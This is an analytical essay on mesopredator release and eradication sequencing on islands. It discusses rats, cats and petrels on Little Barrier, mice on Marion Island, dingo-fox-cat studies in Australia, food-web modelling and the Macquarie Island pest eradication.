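Every season from 1984 on was worse than any earlier season. The table covers only seven seasons up to 1982, with 289 burrow records, and five later seasons, with 166. The number of seasons matters more than the number of burrows because burrows on one ridge share the same weather, food supply and rats. Many of the original burrows became impossible to inspect, and in 2001 the researchers prepared a new set farther east at a similar altitude.

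The timing fits mesopredator release only roughly. In 1981–82, after the cats were gone, 31 percent of petrel burrows succeeded, about the same as before, although rats breed fast enough to have increased by then. Breeding success had fallen in the early 1970s while cats were probably increasing, which is the opposite of what release predicts. Imber and colleagues attribute that fall partly to cats killing breeding adults and partly to poor feeding at sea in 1973–74. Petrels left their eggs unattended about four times as often that season as in the season before, and rats ate every unattended egg that the researchers recorded. The number of eggs rats take therefore depends on the petrels' food supply as well as on the number of rats.

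The evidence that rats were causing most of the breeding failures by the end is much stronger. Imber and colleagues estimated that in 2000–01 and 2002–03 rats took the eggs or chicks of 70 to 90 percent of the pairs that could otherwise have succeeded. Griffiths, Bell and colleagues (2019) report in *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication* that breeding success at high altitude averaged 5 percent before the rat eradication and rose to about 60 percent in the next season. It is hard to think of another cause for such a large rise in one year.

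The argument that losing the cats made the rats more destructive rests on the earlier fall in breeding success and on what the cats ate, not on that jump. Rats were the cats' main prey in August, when the petrels were away, so cats may have been reducing rat numbers just before the petrels came back to breed. Skinks also seem to have declined between the two eradications, as they would if rats had increased. Griffiths and colleagues still describe the increase in rats at high altitude as a hypothesis.

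For the petrels, the researchers had no comparison island that kept both its cats and its rats. Such an island would have shown whether petrels elsewhere also did badly in the 1990s. Whenua Hou, off the south of New Zealand, gives some idea of how much breeding success can vary without any change in cats. Rats were present throughout 1982 to 1998, and breeding success in the higher of two study areas ranged from 0 to 69 percent, averaging 7 percent in El Niño years and 52 percent in other years. Imber and colleagues found no link with El Niño on Little Barrier, but if breeding success varies as much there, a few seasons of data could easily mislead.

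### The difference with altitude

In 2003 the researchers also checked 22 burrows near the coast of Little Barrier Island, at an altitude of 60 meters. Sixty-eight percent of these burrows produced a fledgling, compared with fewer than 9 percent on the high ground in the same season. Both sites had rats but no cats. Breeding success at low altitude hardly changed after the rats were gone, so rats had been doing serious harm only higher up.

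The same pattern appeared on Whenua Hou. After the 1998 rat eradication, breeding success rose from 32 to 77 percent in the high study area but only from 66 to 72 percent in the low one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rayner and colleagues suggested that rats on the lower slopes had more kinds of other food. They still found it "puzzling" that the same species of rat did so little damage there, according to Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats*. Nobody monitored low burrows while the cats were on the island, so the effect of removing cats at low altitude is unknown. However, about 90 percent of the colony nests high up, so rats were harming most of the petrels.

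### Fewer chicks but perhaps more petrels

Rayner told Live Science that the petrel "did better when both cats and rats were on the island". This is true of its breeding success, but the article exaggerates in saying that three times as many chicks died without cats. The share of burrows that failed rose from 68 to 91 percent, an increase of about a third.

Breeding success doesn't show whether the population grew or shrank, because cats also killed birds at or near breeding age. In the 1975–76 season, a colleague of Imber's counted 156 petrels killed by cats along 8 kilometers of track. At that rate, the island's 50 kilometers of track would have had about 975. The researchers found four carcasses off the track for every one on it in their study area, which brings the estimated total to almost 5,000.

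Those losses can be compared with the extra chicks that rats took after the cats were gone. If there were 50,000 breeding pairs, a fall in breeding success from 32 to 9 percent meant 11,500 fewer fledglings a year. About 22 percent of fledglings reach adulthood under the survival rates in Russell and colleagues' petrel model, so this is a loss of about 2,500 future adults. Removing the cats therefore helped the population if at least half of the 5,000 birds that cats killed each year would have gone on to breed.

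This calculation is rough because the mid-1970s seem to have been the worst years for cat predation and the survival rates come mainly from a Hawaiian species. But it is consistent with the argument that adult survival matters more than chick survival in long-lived seabirds, and it casts doubt on the NZ Herald's claim that the cat eradication "backfired".

Removing the cats was not enough to sustain the population. At 9 percent breeding success, 50,000 pairs would add about 1,000 new adults a year, while about 7,000 adults would die even without cats. Imber and colleagues noticed a slow decline that reversed for a time after the cat eradication, but they expected the decline to resume because too few chicks were surviving.

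Nobody has published a full count of the Cook's petrel colony before and after either removal, so the signs of recovery since 2004 are indirect. In the season after the rat eradication, people on the nearby mainland took ten times as many newly fledged petrels to bird rescue centers, and the petrels' calls at night have become much louder and more widespread.

The black petrel, a larger species on the same island, benefited from the cat eradication. Beforehand, there were an estimated 50 to 100 pairs, and cats killed up to 67 percent of the fledglings that emerged from burrows and as many as 28 percent of adults at the colony in some years. Breeding success rose from 50 percent in 1977 to 72 percent in 1996, when the cats were gone but the rats remained. As many as 600 pairs may breed there now. Removing the cats reduced the smaller petrel's breeding success but raised the black petrel's,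 apparently because rats did much less harm to the larger bird.

### Mice on Marion Island

Sealers left mice on Marion Island, a South African island in the sub-Antarctic Indian Ocean, and in 1949 people brought in five cats to control them. The cats' descendants ate burrowing seabirds instead. A shooting and trapping campaign took 14,725 person-hours, and trappers caught the last cat in 1991 (*In 1949, five cats were put ashore on sub-Antarctic Marion Island*, 2026).

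Burrowing petrels have recovered more slowly than biologists hoped, and mice now kill albatross chicks and adults. The albatrosses evolved without land predators and barely defend themselves when mice gnaw at them on their nests. Researchers found the first wounded wandering albatross chicks in 2003 and the first adult victims in 2023.

McClelland, Altwegg and colleagues (2018), in *Climate change leads to increasing population density*, propose climate change as the cause of the growth in mouse numbers, which resembles mesopredator release. They found that the number of mice at the yearly peak rose by 430 percent between 1979–80 and 2008–11. The mice had begun breeding earlier in the year, and the start of breeding was related to the number of days without rain or snow outside the breeding season.

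An earlier start to breeding could alone explain the whole increase. If mice doubled every month while breeding (a rate assumed for illustration), about ten extra weeks would make the peak 5.3 times as high. Losing the cats should mainly have helped mice survive, since cats do not determine when mice breed. The earlier breeding season therefore favors the climate explanation.

The link between weather and breeding does not rule out a contribution from the loss of the cats. The island had cats in 1979–80 and none in 2008–11, so the comparison spans both their loss and the change in weather. Mice that no longer have to hide may also feed better and breed sooner. If dry days became steadily more common over the same three decades, the link can separate the two causes only to the extent that it holds from one year to the next.

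Marion's earlier history also counts against release as the whole explanation. Mice lived there without cats from the sealers' time until 1949, as they did again after the cat eradication, and albatrosses survived that earlier period. If the absence of cats were enough to make mice a serious threat to albatrosses, the damage should have begun long before 1949, although few people were there to notice it.

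Hunger may explain why the attacks started so late. McClelland and colleagues report that mice reduced the total weight of invertebrates by up to a factor of 100 in some habitats. Mice that had eaten most of them would have had more reason to try birds. This would also fit the 12-year gap between the last cat and the first wounded albatross chicks, which is very long for an animal that breeds as fast as a mouse.

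The change in climate is probably the larger cause of the increase in mice, and the loss of the cats may have added to it. As with the rabbits on Macquarie Island, two limits on the population weakened in the same period, and researchers cannot fully separate their effects using the records.

The case for removing the mice is the same under either explanation. The Mouse-Free Marion Project now aims to eradicate them in 2029. Marion Island is more than twice the size of Macquarie, and an operation that misses a few mice fails completely. Cooper (2026) reports in *The Mouse-Free Marion Project continued to spread the word during 2026* that project members attended a workshop in New Zealand in February 2026 on the difficulties of eradicating house mice. Keith Springer, who described the Macquarie eradication, also attended.

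### Dingoes, foxes and cats

The most heated dispute about mesopredator release concerns the dingo, Australia's largest land predator. An adult weighs about 16 kilograms, compared with 7 for a red fox and 3 for a feral cat. Foxes and cats are a major cause of the country's mammal extinctions. If dingoes keep fox and cat numbers low, poisoning dingoes to protect sheep may harm native mammals, and reintroducing dingoes could help them.

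Much of the evidence that dingoes suppress mesopredators comes from comparing the two sides of Australia's dingo fence. *Dingoes and Nature Conservation* (Booth 2026), a policy statement from Australia's Invasive Species Council, cites studies in which foxes were less active and small native mammals more abundant where there were dingoes. But farmers graze sheep on one side of the fence and cattle on the other, and kangaroos are more common where dingoes are scarce. Any of these differences could also affect small mammals.

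Experiments can avoid this problem by removing dingoes from some areas and leaving them in others. Allen and colleagues reported a series of such experiments in *Intraguild relationships between sympatric predators exposed to lethal control* (2013) and found that foxes, cats and goannas (large monitor lizards) did not increase after dingo control. In *Experiments in no-impact control of dingoes* (2014), Johnson, Crowther and colleagues replied that the data did not support this conclusion, because dingoes from the surrounding country soon replaced the ones that died and foxes and cats were never free of them for long. Allen, Allen and colleagues, in *Reply to the criticism by Johnson et al. (2014)*, defended the work as the strongest test possible in open rangeland.

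Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, tried to answer the objection by using fences. Sheep farmers in two parts of semi-arid Queensland had jointly built dingo-proof fences around groups of properties. The fence at Morven enclosed 3,763 square kilometers and the one at Tambo 2,265. Farmers then trapped, shot and poisoned the dingoes inside. At Morven, trappers removed 354 dingoes in the first year after the fence was complete.

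The researchers compared each fenced area with unfenced land next to it. They smoothed patches of sand at 1-kilometer intervals along vehicle tracks, counted the animals that had left footprints on each of three consecutive days, and raked the sand clean after every count. They did this 14 times at each site over four to five years. They had also planned to estimate densities by driving with a spotlight at night, but saw too few animals to do so.

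| Tracks in all surveys | Morven, inside | Morven, outside | Tambo, inside | Tambo, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights of data (all sand plots) | 2,358 | 2,180 | 2,128 | 1,818 |
| Dingo | 64 | 282 | 161 | 208 |
| Fox | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 39 | 21 | 35 | 11 |
| Goanna | 11 | 23 | 3 | 6 |

At Morven, dingoes fell to undetectable levels inside the fence while they increased outside it. Foxes, cats and goannas showed no corresponding increase. Castle and colleagues concluded that dingoes do not suppress these animals at the population level.

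Cat tracks were 1.7 times as frequent inside the fence as outside at Morven, and 2.7 times as frequent at Tambo. The researchers reasonably discount these averages because the areas inside and outside the fences may have differed from the start. They instead tested whether the difference grew over time. With all seasons combined, it did not grow significantly for any of the three mesopredators.

The experiment is better designed than most earlier ones, but its evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. At Tambo, some cattle farmers did not take part in dingo control, and dingoes declined more slowly inside the fence than outside, so only Morven tested the removal of dingoes. There were only 17 fox tracks in 14 surveys, and with counts that low, even a doubling of foxes would be hard to tell from chance. Foxes left no tracks outside the Morven fence, so there was almost no basis for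 comparison.

The baits that farmers at Morven laid at least twice a year also make the result harder to interpret, because they kill foxes and sometimes cats as well as dingoes. Foxes could have benefited from the loss of dingoes and still failed to increase because the baits were killing them too. Castle and colleagues reply that other researchers have claimed to find mesopredator release despite the same problem. That is a fair complaint about inconsistent standards, but their own study still has the problem.

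How much it matters that the poison also kills foxes depends on the question. The experiment measured the total effect of baiting, including the foxes it kills, which is what a farmer needs to know to predict whether baiting dingoes will lead to more foxes. It is much less informative for a park manager deciding whether to bring dingoes back, who needs to know what dingoes do to foxes where nobody is laying poison.

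In *Dingoes can help conserve wildlife and our methods can tell*, Nimmo and colleagues (2015) defended track counts as a good guide to the density of medium-sized and large predators. Castle and colleagues cite them for that reason, and the defence makes it harder for supporters of the dingo's role to object to the use of footprints. Nimmo and colleagues also argued that Australia's mammals are in too much danger for managers to wait for perfect evidence. That argument would justify trying dingoes in some places even if the evidence for suppression is mixed. But dingoes also eat rare mammals, and Booth notes that a fence to keep dingoes out probably saved the northern hairy-nosed wombat from extinction.

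Some researchers now propose to test the effect of adding dingoes. One plan would realign the dingo fence beside Sturt National Park in New South Wales so that dingoes could return to part of the park, where researchers would monitor the results for several years. If the restored area were not baited, they would avoid confusing the effects of losing dingoes with those of poisoning foxes.

### Why camera and track counts can mislead

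Most studies of dingoes, foxes and cats compare counts from cameras or sand plots at different places or times and look for a negative correlation. A camera photographs an animal only when the animal walks past, so the number of photographs depends on how many animals there are and how much each one moves. Suppose that 20 cats each pass a camera five times in a season, giving 100 photographs. If the dingoes disappear and the cats start using the open tracks where researchers put cameras, each cat might pass ten times. The camera then records twice as many cats, although there are still only 20. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.)

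Such a change in behavior may affect the cats' prey, but it is not an increase in the number of cats. Booth cites a 2019 study by Fancourt and colleagues, who warned that raw camera rates, track counts and spotlight counts are often unrelated to abundance. This conflicts with the view of Nimmo and colleagues, and whether such counts reflect abundance probably depends on the species and camera placement. Methods that identify individual cats by their markings, or that estimate the chance of detecting an animal that is present, reduce the problem.

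Even with perfect counts, comparing sites could give the wrong answer, because good habitat tends to support more of every predator. For example, a rich site might be able to support 200 cats and a poor one 50. If the rich site has 20 dingoes and the poor one has 5, and each dingo lowers the number of cats by 2 percent of what the site could support, the rich site ends up with 120 cats and the poor one with 45. Dingoes have reduced the cats at both sites, but the site with more dingoes still has more cats, so a reader could wrongly conclude from a simple correlation that dingoes do cats no harm.

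Mesopredator release can also appear to have occurred when it has not. Sheep farmers kill dingoes, and a sheep farm may offer foxes plenty of lambs and carcasses. Foxes would then be most common where dingoes are rarest, whether or not dingoes have any effect on them.

Castle and colleagues looked for correlations between predators inside and outside each fence, using 14 surveys at each site. They found no significant correlation between dingoes and either foxes or cats. With so few surveys, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Dingoes would therefore have to account for more than a quarter of the variation in foxes or cats, so the study could have missed weaker suppression.

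### Tasmanian devils and cats

A contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, Tasmania's largest native predator, has served as a removal experiment without poison. Devil facial tumor disease, which affects no other species, appeared in the northeast of the island in the 1990s and has since spread across most of it, killing most of the devils in the places it reached.

*A native apex predator limits an invasive mesopredator and protects native prey* (Cunningham, Johnson and Jones, 2020) uses the spread of devil facial tumour disease to test whether Tasmanian devils limit feral cats. Cats were about 58 percent more abundant where devils had declined, and this increase was associated with fewer bandicoots, small native marsupials that cats eat. Devils had less effect on the native mesopredator in the study than on cats.

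If cats are 58 percent more abundant without healthy devil populations, devils had been keeping them about 37 percent below that level (1 − 1/1.58 = 0.37). Managers need this figure, among others, to predict the effect of removing a top predator, but few studies provide it. The true figure could be higher, because the disease reduced the devil population without eliminating it.

The result is better evidence of release than a comparison across the dingo fence, because the disease removed one predator but not the others. But it still compares different places, and some of the difference in cats may come from habitat, because the disease spread from east to west and western Tasmania is wetter and has different vegetation. Surveys of the same sites before and after the disease arrived would be more convincing.

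The devil and Queensland studies could both be right despite their contrasting results. They involved different predators, and the Queensland farmers were poisoning the mesopredators along with the dingoes. Suppression may also vary from place to place. Booth cites evidence that dingoes must be fairly numerous to limit foxes, and that foxes and cats escape them more easily in dense vegetation.

### How often release happens

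Reviews differ widely in how much support they find for mesopredator release. More than 95 percent of the studies that Ritchie and Johnson collected in 2009 were consistent with suppression or release. A 2025 review of European predators by van Schaik and colleagues found that the evidence mostly supported release in only 10 of 38 pairings of a larger predator with a smaller one. The first figure counts studies and the second counts pairings, so a pair of species that many researchers have studied can make up a large share of the first count but appears only once in the second.

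Castle, Kennedy and Allen (2023), in *Stuck in the mud*, applied a stricter test to the dingo literature by asking whether each study had a treatment, an untreated comparison area and random assignment. They judged 31 of 36 studies published between 2012 and 2022 incapable of showing cause and effect. Of all 76 studies since 1993, eight passed, and all eight found that dingoes did not suppress mesopredators.

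That score is not decisive, because the scale rates a study's design but not how many animals the researchers detected or whether they succeeded in removing the dingoes. Benjamin Allen, one of the three reviewers, also co-authored the 2013 experiments and the fenced experiment. In the fenced experiment, farmers chose where the fences went, and the researchers treated the choice as "essentially randomised". A less sympathetic reviewer might not have accepted that. Still, the review shows that the confident claims on the other side are based mostly on correlations.

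Booth also describes a 2018 analysis by Hunter and colleagues that combined the results of 34 papers on dingo and fox control. Fox numbers tended to increase after dingo removal, but the effect was not statistically significant. Cat numbers did not change significantly on average after dingo removal, though they tended to increase after fox removal.

The same analysis found that small native mammals declined after dingo removal. Kangaroos increased, and Hunter and colleagues suggest that the extra grazing harmed the small mammals more than foxes or cats did. If so, removing dingoes harmed small mammals indirectly, mainly by increasing kangaroo numbers, and a study that counted only predators would have missed the cause.

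## Choosing the order of removal and monitoring the result

Planners usually have to choose an order of removal without knowing how strongly rats or rabbits will respond to the loss of cats. They can remove all the pests at once, start with the smaller species, start with the top predator and accept the risk of release, or wait for better methods.

### The case for each order

Removing every pest at once leaves none to multiply after the others are gone. It can also save money, because one expedition can use the same ships and helicopters against several species, and these make up much of the cost. On Macquarie Island, rabbits, rats and mice were all vulnerable to the same poisoned bait, so Springer considers a combined operation cheaper and more efficient than separate ones.

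A combined operation is difficult because it needs a method that works for every species at once. If each of three species had the worldwide success rate of 88 percent and the failures were independent, all three removals would succeed only 68 percent of the time (0.88³ = 0.68). The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because bad weather or a gap in the baiting tends to affect all the species together. But a partial failure could remove the rats and leave the mice, which may be worse than leaving both.

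Removing the smaller species first prevents it from increasing when the top predator goes. Fan and colleagues recommended removing rats first. The risk is that cats deprived of rats or rabbits will eat more native birds, as they did on Macquarie when the myxoma virus made rabbits scarce. Sometimes the smaller species can't be removed. According to *Act for the best, prepare for the worst* (Willacy, Legge and McDonald-Madden, 2025), rat eradication is not feasible at present on Christmas Island because land crabs interfere with traps and poison bait. Local control lowers rat numbers there for short periods.

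Removing the top predator first makes sense if it does most of the direct harm and a method exists for removing it but not the others. This was the case on Macquarie in the 1990s. The island covers 12,785 hectares, and even when planning for the combined operation began several years later, nobody had tried to clear ship rats from an island larger than about 1,000 hectares or house mice from one larger than about 800.

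Waiting for better methods lets the pests keep limiting one another, but the harm they already do continues. If managers had left the cats on Macquarie until the baiting of 2011, the cats would have hunted for another 11 years and, at the 1970s rate of 60,000 seabirds a year, killed 660,000 birds. The rate had probably fallen by 2000 because there were fewer cats, but even a tenth of that total would have been a large loss to accept for some control of the rabbits.

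### Rules of thumb and their limits

Bode, Baker and Plein (2015), in *Eradicating down the food chain*, looked for an order of removal that would suit many islands. They modeled islands where an introduced predator eats two prey species, one introduced and one native, and used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to find the best way to spend a limited budget. The best strategy was to spend everything on the predator first and shift to the introduced prey later. A gradual shift worked best, but an abrupt one did almost as well. Splitting the money between the predator and the introduced prey from the start was substantially worse. The same order came out best in their case study of California's Channel Islands.

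The advice changes if the second introduced species also eats the native one. Baker and Bode, in *Recent advances of quantitative modelling to support invasive species eradication on islands*, say that removing a top predator and a mesopredator at the same time is generally best. The analysis behind this advice found that removing them one after the other can cost less but may leave the native species worse off. If they are removed in sequence, the best order depends mainly on whether the mesopredator prefers the native species or other food.

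Macquarie Island fits both descriptions. Cats ate rabbits and petrels, which suggests removing the cats first. But cats also ate rats, and rats ate petrels, which suggests removing cats and rats together. Neither rule includes the plants that the rabbits ate. A planner can safely apply such a rule only after checking that it omits no important species, which requires modeling more of the food web.

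### How qualitative food-web modeling works

Large numerical models need far more data than is available for most islands. Baker and Bode describe a plan for just three islands that required 204 estimates of how abundant native species would be with different combinations of pests. Qualitative modeling avoids this problem because it requires only knowing which species affect each other and whether each effect is positive or negative. The steps are easiest to follow using an invented example of a small island with cats, rats, seabirds and skinks.

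The modeler first draws an arrow for each effect and gives it a sign. Cats have a negative effect on rats, seabirds and skinks, and rats have a negative effect on seabirds and skinks. Each population also limits its own growth. For simplicity, suppose that managers set the number of cats and that rats eat mostly other food, so seabirds and skinks do not affect rat numbers.

Experts often disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram. *The QPress*, a guide from the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research to one software package for this work, uses an example with five rival diagrams of the snowshoe hare, its main predator and the vegetation. A modeler can run all the plausible diagrams and see whether they lead to different advice.

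Next, a computer gives each arrow a random strength, here between 0 and 1, and repeats this thousands of times. Each set of strengths is one possible version of the island. Let *a* be the strength of the cats' effect on seabirds, *b* their effect on rats, and *c* the rats' effect on seabirds. If each population's limit on itself has a strength of 1, then removing one unit of cats lets rats increase by *b*, and the long-term change in seabirds is

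*a* − *bc*.

The direct effect is *a*, and the indirect effect through rats is −*bc*. A larger web has many such paths, and the computer adds them using matrix algebra. If A is the table of link strengths and *p* lists the pressure managers apply to each species, the long-term changes in the populations are −A⁻¹*p*. The computer also discards any version of the web in which the populations would never stabilize.

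The modeler then discards versions that contradict what people already know about the island. Suppose a disease once killed many of the cats, and skinks then became scarcer. If *d* and *e* are the effects of cats and rats on skinks, the change in skinks is *d* − *be*, so the modeler can discard the three-quarters of versions in which *be* is no greater than *d*.

Finally, the modeler simulates each removal in the remaining versions and counts how often each species increases or decreases. Removing only cats increases seabirds in 75 percent of versions before the skink test is applied. This share falls to 67 percent among the versions that pass the test, because they tend to have a stronger link from cats to rats. Removing both cats and rats increases seabirds in every version.

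The 67 percent depends on the range of the random strengths, which nobody has measured, so it is not the probability that removing the cats will help. If the rats' effect on seabirds can be anything from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the original 75 percent falls to 55 percent, even though the diagram is the same. A result that holds in every version is much more useful because it does not depend on the strengths. The count also treats a tiny increase in seabirds the same as a doubling, and the calculation is less reliable for large changes, such as the removal of an entire population.

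### What little data could settle on Christmas Island

Han, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, used two methods to model the management of cats and rats on Christmas Island. The first counted how often each species rose or fell, but the results were too ambiguous to support any recommendation. The second, which they call Boolean, looked for rules about how the species respond, without assigning probabilities.

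On the invented island, seabirds can decline after a cat removal only if rats increase, whatever the strengths of the links. Managers can't use this rule to estimate how likely a decline is, but it gives them a reason to monitor the rats. On Christmas Island, the Boolean results suggested that managing cats alone was risky for native species and that adding rat control would reduce the risk. Han and colleagues advised managers with limited money to control rats where the native species of greatest concern live.

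By 2018, managers had reduced the island's cats by about 80 percent. Willacy and colleagues compiled studies of red-tailed tropicbird nests and found that the average failure rate fell from 69 percent over seven seasons before cat control to 37 percent over three seasons afterwards. Rats destroyed 6 or 7 percent of nests in the two earlier studies that could identify them as the cause, and between 0 and 6 percent in 2017 and 2018. Cameras recorded slightly more rat activity at nests, but there was no sign that rats were doing more harm.

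This is encouraging, though less conclusive than the averages make it seem. Before cat control, the failure rate varied between 34 and 93 percent from season to season, so ordinary variation could account for part of the improvement. The two later seasons with data on rats included only 87 nests, which is enough to rule out a very large increase in rat predation but not a modest one. Smaller native birds, which rats can attack more easily, may also have fared differently.

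The food-web diagram identified rats as a risk, but only field data could show how serious the risk was for a particular bird.

### The combined operation on Macquarie Island

Ben Raymond of the Australian Antarctic Division and his colleagues used qualitative models to study the combined removal of rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island. They published the results in early 2011, before the main baiting, and the Agreement on the Conservation of Albatrosses and Petrels (ACAP) reproduced their summary in *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011). The team combined the results of many possible models to allow for uncertainty about the links between species. In these models, removing only one or two of the pests generally left native species still being damaged, while removing all three led to the recovery of tall tussock and of seabirds that nest in burrows and on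 the surface.

The researchers also identified two risks. One was that mice might survive, as they did in nearly half of the simulated attempts to remove all three pests, according to Pyper, in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*. Rats seem to suppress mice in parts of the island, so removing the rats would favor the mice even as the bait killed them. The other risk was an increase in redpolls and starlings, non-native birds that probably flew to the island in the early 1900s, which could reduce the number of large invertebrates and change the vegetation.

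The operation had already failed once. Baiting began on June 2, 2010, but low cloud and high winds grounded the helicopters for three weeks. The team gave up in late July after covering about 8 percent of the island. Continuing into spring would have poisoned more of the returning wildlife, with no guarantee of finishing.

For the second attempt, the team changed its preparations to protect skuas and other scavenging birds. In February 2011, staff spread rabbit hemorrhagic disease virus on 200 kilograms of grated carrot at ten sites, early enough for the dead rabbits to disappear before the poison arrived. Searchers found 0.93 carcasses per baited hectare in 2010 and 0.11 in 2011, even though in 2011 they searched harder and the helicopters covered the ground twice.

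Four helicopters completed the first bait drop by May 19 and the second by June 20. They spread 24 kilograms of bait per hectare on the plateau and up to 44 on the coast. A third drop covered places that had held many rabbits or that suited rats especially well, such as the edges of penguin colonies. The team also baited every offshore rock stack, whether or not anyone had seen rats there.

Hunters with trained dogs began looking for surviving rabbits in August. Planners had expected more than a hundred survivors, but the hunters killed only 13, including a litter of four. They searched until March 2014 and covered more than 92,000 kilometers on foot. For the last year, two staff with three rodent-detection dogs also searched for rats and mice. They found none, and the managers declared all three eradications successful. The operation used about A$20 million of its A$24.7 million budget,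 even though the team had to repeat the baiting.

Botanists who measured long-term plots in the summers of 2012–13 and 2013–14 found that native plants had already recovered substantially in extent and diversity. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* (2024) describes tussock twice the height of a man on slopes that rabbits had stripped. The roots are stabilizing those slopes, where albatrosses nest. Springer reports more breeding activity or better breeding success in blue, grey, Cape, soft-plumaged and diving petrels. Antarctic terns, which used to nest on rock stacks, now nest on cobblestone beaches.

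| Result of the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tall tussock recovers | It recovered strongly |
| Burrow- and surface-nesting seabirds recover | Several petrels increased or bred more successfully |
| Mice may survive | No mice survived |
| Redpolls and starlings may increase | Neither Springer nor the Australian Antarctic Division gives figures |
| Removing one or two pests leaves continuing damage | Untested, since all three are gone |

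The model's match with the tussock result does little to confirm it, because the 1975 fence had already shown that large native plants grow back without rabbits. The seabird result is also a weak test, because petrels had been returning since the cat eradication and nobody can say how much of the later increase came from removing the rats.

The survival of mice was a less obvious possibility, and it did not occur. A single success cannot refute a model in which the mice died out about half the time, but it does point to a limitation of the method. Models of this kind usually treat a removal as steady pressure on a population, which the release from rats can outweigh. The bait, however, killed rats and mice within weeks of each other. Mice could have benefited from the loss of the rats only if some of them had survived the baiting, and that depended on whether every mouse found enough bait,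 which a diagram of who eats whom does not show. Raymond had a stronger argument in 2011, when he told a conference that earlier eradication attempts on other islands had failed more often with mice than with rats.

### How often native species gain or lose

The 88 percent success rate counts eradications that removed the pest, whether or not native species recovered. In 2016, Holly Jones and colleagues published the best-known survey of how eradications affected native animals. It recorded benefits to 236 species, a figure that Baker and Bode also cite, and harm to only seven.

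Some species have recovered dramatically after eradications. The New Zealand storm petrel, thought extinct for over 150 years, was found breeding on Little Barrier Island after the removal of cats and rats. According to UC Santa Cruz, the Scripps's murrelet is no longer a candidate for protection under the US Endangered Species Act, following the eradication of rats from Anacapa Island in California.

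The ratio of 236 to seven strongly suggests that removing introduced mammals usually helps, but it makes harm look rarer than it is. Biologists mostly monitor the species that an eradication was supposed to help, so they are more likely to record gains than losses elsewhere in the food web. The survey also counted only animals, so it left out damage to plants, such as the damage on Macquarie. And it combined all kinds of eradication, whereas a planner deciding whether to remove cats and leave rats needs to know what happened on islands where others did the same. The eight studies that Ballari and colleagues found are too few to answer that.

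Few managers collect the data that would fill the gap, since monitoring usually ends once the pest is gone. Springer says that a lack of money hampered systematic study of the changes on Macquarie. Often the plan also gives managers little reason to monitor other species. According to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, eradication programs have removed introduced vertebrates from at least 170 Australian islands, including two or more species from 96 of them, but very few of the plans set clear objectives beyond removing the pest.

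### When to stop searching for the pest

Confirming that the pest is gone is difficult because the last few animals are the hardest to find. Many projects declare success after a fixed period without a sighting, as the Macquarie team did after two years. A more exact approach is to use the amount of searching and the chance of detecting a survivor to estimate the probability that the pest is gone. On Santa Cruz Island, managers declared the pigs eradicated once that probability passed 95 percent.

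Baker and Bode point out that any such threshold is arbitrary and describe an alternative based on cost. In an invented example, another search of the island costs $1 million, and stopping too early costs $20 million because the pest recovers and the whole operation has to start again. Managers should keep searching until the chance that any animals survive falls below 5 percent, since 5 percent of $20 million is $1 million. The cost of a failure is hard to estimate, and a failure can also make it harder to raise money for the next project.

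### Telling causes apart

Macquarie Island lost its cats and its virus supply at nearly the same time. Better monitoring could not have prevented this, but a plan made before the cats were removed could have helped researchers distinguish some of the possible causes of the changes that followed.

Such a plan needs several years of counts beforehand because breeding success varies so much between seasons. In the Christmas Island studies, nest failure varied with a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points. With three seasons before a removal and three after, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 16 points (20 × √(1/3 + 1/3)), so only a change of more than about 33 points would stand out clearly from chance. Eight seasons on each side would lower that threshold to 20 points.

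If something else changes at the same time as the removal, such as the climate or the supply of fish, monitoring for more seasons does not help separate the two effects. The plan also needs a comparison site where the pest remains. If breeding success rises from 40 to 60 percent on the cleared island and from 40 to 52 percent on a similar island that still has cats (invented numbers), the removal probably accounts for about 8 points of the 20-point gain. This assumes that both islands would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which counts from before the removal can help to check.

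*Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* shows the value of resampling islands after eradication. The study covered eight islands in New Zealand's Cook Strait. Two had never had rodents, two still had them, two had been cleared, and at two more, conservationists were also bringing back seabirds. The researchers measured a heavy form of nitrogen that seabirds carry ashore from the ocean in their droppings. Levels on cleared islands were between those on invaded and never-invaded islands, which looks like a recovery in progress. But samples from 2022 showed no detectable change on the cleared islands since 2006–07, and levels did not rise with time since eradication, which ranged from 7 to 32 years. Earlier research had predicted full recovery within about 28 to 39 years.

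The only island that changed was one that still had rats, where seabirds had unexpectedly returned. Comparison sites can therefore change for reasons unrelated to eradication, so a plan should include several.

Fenced plots on Macquarie made it clear that rabbits were destroying the vegetation, and plant growth inside a fence from year to year shows the effect of weather alone. But the plots could not show whether rabbits had increased because the cats were gone, the virus was failing or food was abundant.

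Managers could have separated those causes only by changing them at different times or in different places. They saved the last of the virus for the worst-damaged places, which limited the harm but meant that the treated areas differed from the untreated ones from the start. If they had chosen some of the treated areas at random, comparing rabbit numbers would have given a fair estimate of the virus's remaining effect after the cats had gone. The areas would have had to be far apart, because fleas and rabbits moving between them would have reduced the difference.

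Staggered removal applies the same idea to the pests. On South Georgia, glaciers divide the rats into populations that do not mix, so managers could clear them one at a time. On Dirk Hartog Island in Western Australia and in the Channel Islands, managers built fences across the islands to divide the pests in the same way. They did this to reduce the cost and the risk of failure, but the sequence is also useful for research. If mice increase in each area soon after the rats disappear from it, and not before, a change in the weather is an unlikely explanation. However, native species in the last area have to wait, and surviving pests may cross back into the first.

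### A threshold that triggers a response

Managers who remove a top predator first can decide in advance how much harm from the mesopredator they will tolerate. Willacy and colleagues worked out such a limit for the tropicbirds on Christmas Island. They simulated the population 1,000 times over 100 years, using local data on survival and breeding where possible, and raised the share of nests lost to rats in steps of 10 percentage points.

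| Nests destroyed by rats | Yearly growth rate of tropicbirds | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% (current) | 0.15 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.01 | 64% |
| 50% | −0.10 | Over 90% |
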